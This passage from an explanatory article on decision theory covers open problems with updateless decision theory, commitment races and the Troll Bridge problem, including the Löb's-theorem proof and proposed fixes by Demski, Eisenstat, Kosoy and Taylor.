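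The researcher Vanessa Kosoy gives a reason to think that no theory can remove the problem entirely. An agent following any sensible theory swerves when its opponent is a rock labelled "straight". If the theory also gave a single answer in every game, two agents following it would have to treat each other symmetrically, for example by tossing a shared coin to decide who swerves. The rock would then do better against one of these agents than they do against each other, so the best way to play chicken depends on who else is playing.

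### Dai's doubts about UDT

In 2023 Dai, who had mostly stopped working on decision theory by then, wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was on the right track. He thought philosophers might have been more interested in the research if its supporters had presented it as showing that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized. His list of open problems included commitment races and the lack of a workable way to ignore mathematical facts. It also included the assumption that an agent can read its own source code, which leaves it unclear how humans should reason about whether their choices match anyone else's.

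Another puzzle involves two UDT agents and one CDT agent. An organizer picks two of them at random to play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and nobody can tell which agent is which. A UDT agent that gets picked has an even chance of meeting the other UDT agent. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, each UDT agent averages 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5 if both cooperate, and gets 1 if both defect. They therefore cooperate, and the CDT agent defects and gets 4. If the CDT agent became a UDT agent, all three would cooperate and it would get only 3. Dai asked how UDT can be called an advance if a CDT agent has good reason not to adopt it.

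One reply was that you always benefit when others think their choices are tied to yours and you know they aren't. Slepnev suggested that any small group could exploit a larger one this way, whatever theory its members used. Dai pointed out that the advantage isn't symmetrical, because with two CDT agents and one UDT agent, everyone defects and the UDT agent gets no more than the others.

Kosoy thought Dai was too pessimistic, and described a theory she was developing in which agents haggle. Each agent starts by aiming for its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demands. When a group of agents can guarantee what its members demand, the group fixes its strategy and the rest continue. If the three players are identical, they all end up cooperating. A player that lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two can end up defecting while they cooperate, and if all three lower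 theirs at very different speeds, they may all defect. Dai found this plausible if the mathematics worked, but he didn't want the answer to depend on an arbitrary prior. Kosoy replied that no prior is best in every universe.

### Choosing whom to follow

A proposal called open-minded updatelessness lets an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. The agent then chooses its strategy by the revised prior, still counting possibilities that its observations rule out. Soto sees this as a way to find commitments that look safe given what we now know about game theory, but doesn't think it removes the trade-off.

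Nesov instead regards an updateless decision as one made by a different agent that knows less. Deciding how much to forget therefore means deciding which agent's policy to follow. All versions of the original agent, including those in branches that a calculation has refuted, can follow the same less informed agent, which keeps their actions consistent. In the bet on pi, that would be an agent that doesn't know the digit.

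A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a 2026 post about cooperation between parties that can't communicate, extends a similar idea to agents with different goals. The agents agree to let a shared computation, which the comment calls a contract, influence what they do. Each agent picks a contract that suits its values without first working out the consequences of signing, because those depend on who else signs. The contract is also an agent, and after the others sign, it chooses an updateless policy for all of them. This policy can depend on who signed, so each agent has some influence over the terms.

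In a commitment race, each driver tries to settle its own policy before the other does. With a contract, the drivers could sign based on what they have learned and leave the updateless choice to the contract, but they would still have to choose the same contract. Other commenters on the post doubted that parties with no contact could do so, because each would have to consider an enormous number of possible partners with different goals.

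## The troll bridge: when a valid proof advises against a harmless action

In the bet on pi, an agent loses money by using a fact it has correctly worked out. In Demski's *Troll Bridge*, an agent loses out because of a valid proof about its own choice. The agent would like to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. In the first version, the dumb reason is that the agent's logic is inconsistent:

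```
def U():
    if A() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA is inconsistent else 10
    return 0
```

If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, a program that simply returns "cross" gets 10. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who had posed the same problem without the bridge in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*.

### The proof

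A proof-based agent takes the action with the highest provable utility. Staying provably leads to 0, so the decision comes down to one test:

```
def A():
    if PA proves "A() == cross implies U() == 10":
        return "cross"
    return "stay"
```

Write C for "the agent crosses". The argument runs inside PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves C → U = −10, and that the agent crosses all the same.
2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves C → U = 10. So PA proves that as well.
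3. PA therefore proves that crossing leads to two different utilities, and hence that the agent doesn't cross.
4. But PA can check the proof mentioned in step 2 and see from the code that the agent crosses when such a proof exists. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
5. PA is then inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
6. Steps 1 to 5 show that if PA proves C → U = −10, then C → U = −10 is true.
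7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C → U = −10.

If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing leads to 10, so the agent stays and gets 0.

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent could go wrong by finding a misleading proof before a better one. In the troll bridge problem there is no better proof to find, because PA proves only one utility for crossing. A longer search or a different search order would change nothing. The chicken rule doesn't help either, because PA never proves that the agent stays. PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, so a proof that the agent stays would also prove PA's consistency.

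Preferring short proofs also leads to the wrong conclusion that crossing is bad. Eisenstat devised the problem as a counterexample to a conjecture of Garrabrant's, roughly that if a premise implies one statement by a short proof and the opposite only by a much longer one, the first statement is what would really follow. Eisenstat gave the agent a limit on proof length. The length of the proof that crossing is bad grows only with the logarithm of this limit. PA can also prove that crossing leads to 10. This proof traces the agent's whole computation to show that it stays, so "if the agent crosses, it gets 10" is true simply because the "if" part is false. But the proof must be longer than the limit, since otherwise the agent would have found it and crossed.

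One commenter objected that the argument depends on the last line of the agent's code, which makes it stay if it finds no reason to cross. Demski replied that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on such a detail. One can also adapt the troll to an agent with a different default, so that he blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses for a reason that counts as dumb for that agent.

### An agent that can take risks

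Demski objects that the proof-based agent is certain the bridge would blow up, when it ought to be unsure. He doesn't blame it for staying, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that the bridge is safe if its safety depends on PA being consistent. An agent that uses probabilities should be able to do better by crossing as a calculated risk.

He therefore considers an EDT agent that gives probability zero to anything its logic refutes. It follows two rules:

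- If crossing has probability zero, cross. If staying has probability zero, stay.
- Otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and stay if the two are equal.

The first rule is the chicken rule stated in terms of probabilities. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule.

Suppose that the agent's logic proves that crossing leads to −10, and that the agent crosses anyway. The agent believes what its logic proves, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It must therefore have crossed under the first rule, not the second, so the troll blows up the bridge. Once again the claim is true if it is provable, so it is provable by Löb's theorem. The agent becomes certain that crossing leads to −10, and stays.

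The size of the loss makes no difference. Suppose that being blown up cost only 0.000001. An agent that gave this a probability of r would expect

$$10(1-r) - 0.000001\,r$$

from crossing, so it should cross unless r was above about 99.99999%. Demski's agent stays however unlikely it thinks it is that its logic is faulty. It doesn't have to know all the consequences of its beliefs, either. It only has to accept the proofs it finds and eventually find this one, which is short.

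An agent can come to refuse the bridge even after long experience of crossing it safely. Demski describes an agent built on logical induction that meets the bridge repeatedly and sometimes acts at random. The troll counts a random crossing as a dumb one. The agent may cross for good reasons for a long time, getting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops. Demski reports this result without giving the derivation. A simple learner that does no logical reasoning can also fail to cross, if it expects little from the bridge and every experimental crossing ends in an explosion. But if it starts out optimistic, it keeps crossing. Demski finds it disturbing that the logical agent ends up refusing to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

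Demski calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". An EDT agent avoids smoking because smoking would be evidence of a lesion, and the proof-based agent avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence of faulty logic. But staying doesn't repair the logic, just as not smoking doesn't remove the lesion. He sees the proof-based agent as a kind of EDT agent. Both evaluate an action by adding it to what they know, as if they had observed it, and working out what follows.

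### Is the refusal reasonable?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the proof-based agent was perfectly sane. The commenter reasoned that if the agent crossed, it must have proved that crossing was a good idea, and therefore proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent agent can do that, so the agent should not cross.

Demski answered with an example from chess. A player sees that he can force checkmate in four moves by putting his queen in danger. But he reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so he doesn't make the move. This is bad reasoning, because he should evaluate the move first and then use the result to judge the player.

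The commenter replied that someone whose skill varies from day to day should be wary of moves that tempt him on his bad days. Demski conceded this, but still objected to reasoning in a circle. A player might think a move is bad only because he would play badly after it, and expect to play badly only because the move is bad. Demski allowed that the proof-based agent might not be reasoning this way. It seemed clear to him that the agent with probabilities was, since nothing outside the argument gives it a reason to think that crossing is dumb.

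Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for an observer rather than for the agent itself. An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the proofs that guided Slepnev's agent were useless to an observer.

The defence seems good for an agent that refuses to act without proof. It doesn't excuse an agent that is willing to gamble, which turns down a very favourable bet because it has become certain of losing.

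### Believing proofs less firmly

The argument against crossing works only if the agent believes whatever its logic proves. An ordinary logical inductor does, because once a statement is proved, a trader can bet any amount on it without risk and push its price towards $1. *Passing Troll Bridge* constructs an inductor that limits how much traders can bet. The price of a proved statement may then stay low, so the agent might cross despite a proof that crossing is bad. The claim that crossing is bad could then be provable without being true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the proof against crossing never appears. The post describes its solution as "horribly hacky", and one step remains unproved.

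Demski returned to the problem in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), calling this approach interesting but unprincipled. Tightening the link between proof and belief improves the agent's beliefs, since any trader who reads proofs can profit from a market whose prices don't reflect them. But here it makes the agent's decision much worse, and the theory of good belief doesn't explain why the link should be loose in this one case.

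A commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reached the proof. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are still unreliable. Policy selection had the same difficulty with weak predictors. The commenter also suggested letting the agent find the proof and then return to its earlier state of mind. Demski replied with an example in which Omega does nothing to agents that never notice his scheme. If an agent does notice, Omega rewards it for one particular action and punishes it for any other. An agent that noticed and then made itself forget would act as if it had never noticed, and Omega would punish it.

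### Consequences that are not implications

Eisenstat attributed the problem to the direction of the reasoning. We think of the proof search as causing the agent's action, but the argument works back from the action to what the search must have found, and from there to the inconsistency of PA. This is logically valid but "causally backwards". Eisenstat wrote that logic still lacked a good equivalent of cutting a node off from its causes in a causal graph.

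Demski's proposal is to give the agent a separate set of beliefs about what would happen if it acted. He writes C(A|B) for "if B were the case, A would be", and starts from a single rule:

$$C(A \mid B) \wedge B \rightarrow A$$

If the agent believes that crossing would bring it 10, and it crosses, then it must get 10. The rule doesn't limit what the agent believes about actions it doesn't take. So the agent could have a proof that crossing implies −10 and still cross because it expects 10. Crossing would then no longer have to be dumb, so the argument would fail.

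But Demski argues that if an agent's expectations of this kind differ from its ordinary conditional expectations, someone can sell it a set of bets that together are sure to lose money. He therefore wants the two to agree in every real situation but to be free to differ in situations the agent only supposes.

Suppose an agent's conditional expectation for crossing and its other expectation are both 10. Suppose also, as the troll bridge argument does, that its logic proves that crossing leads to −10. The conditional expectation drops to −10, but the other stays at 10, so the agent crosses for an ordinary reason and the bridge holds. The supposed proof would then have a false conclusion. The agent's logic therefore can't derive that conclusion from the assumption that it is provable, so no such proof appears and the two expectations never actually differ.

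A nastier troll might blow up the bridge whenever the two differed. Demski answers that this troll would punish everyone who doesn't decide as an EDT agent would. Since EDT agents don't cross, nobody could cross safely, and staying would be correct.

A critic found it worrying that such an agent could, even in principle, keep an expectation that it had proved wrong. Demski called this the sacrifice he was making to solve the problem. Any solution seems to need a similar sacrifice, because an agent whose expectations follow every provable implication will always be misled by the argument.

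Explaining where the new beliefs should come from is harder. Building in an unshakable belief that crossing is worth 10 would solve only this problem, by stipulating the answer. Demski wants the agent to learn from experience, for instance by crossing many similar bridges, but his single rule is too weak for that. He illustrates this with a Newcomb's problem in which the boxes hold $1 and $10. An agent that starts out reasoning like CDT may take one box, find $10, and conclude that taking both would have given it $11. It can believe this forever, because it never sees what the other choice would have yielded that time. Demski thought further rules, or a new kind of conditional bet whose price doesn't automatically follow proofs, might fix this. He felt the problem was "mostly settled" apart from the mathematics, but he hadn't yet constructed a working theory.

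Jessica Taylor suggested another way to avoid supposing the impossible in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020). An agent considering a different action should suppose that its source code is different too, since its actual code could never have produced that action. She said that whether this gets an agent across the bridge depends on which other code it imagines. If it imagines its own code with a special exception for bridges, a troll could fairly call that a dumb reason. Demski worried that the imagined world might be strange. Suppose an agent has learned over many rounds that going left gives 10 and going right gives 5. To consider going right, it must imagine being a program that goes right despite this experience. Such programs might mostly exist in worlds where going right gives 100, and the agent might then go right for no good reason.

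An agent also can't simply refuse to reason backwards from its action, because in Newcomb's problem it gets the million by inferring from its choice what a predictor did earlier. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* proposed adding to logic an ordering of which facts cause which, and letting the agent use only proofs that follow the order. The predictor's output could then come after the agent's choice, and the consistency of PA before it. Provable implication doesn't separate these cases, because it covers everything that would have to be true if the agent crossed, including whatever would have had to go wrong to make it cross. Someone would have to work out the ordering before the proposal could be used.
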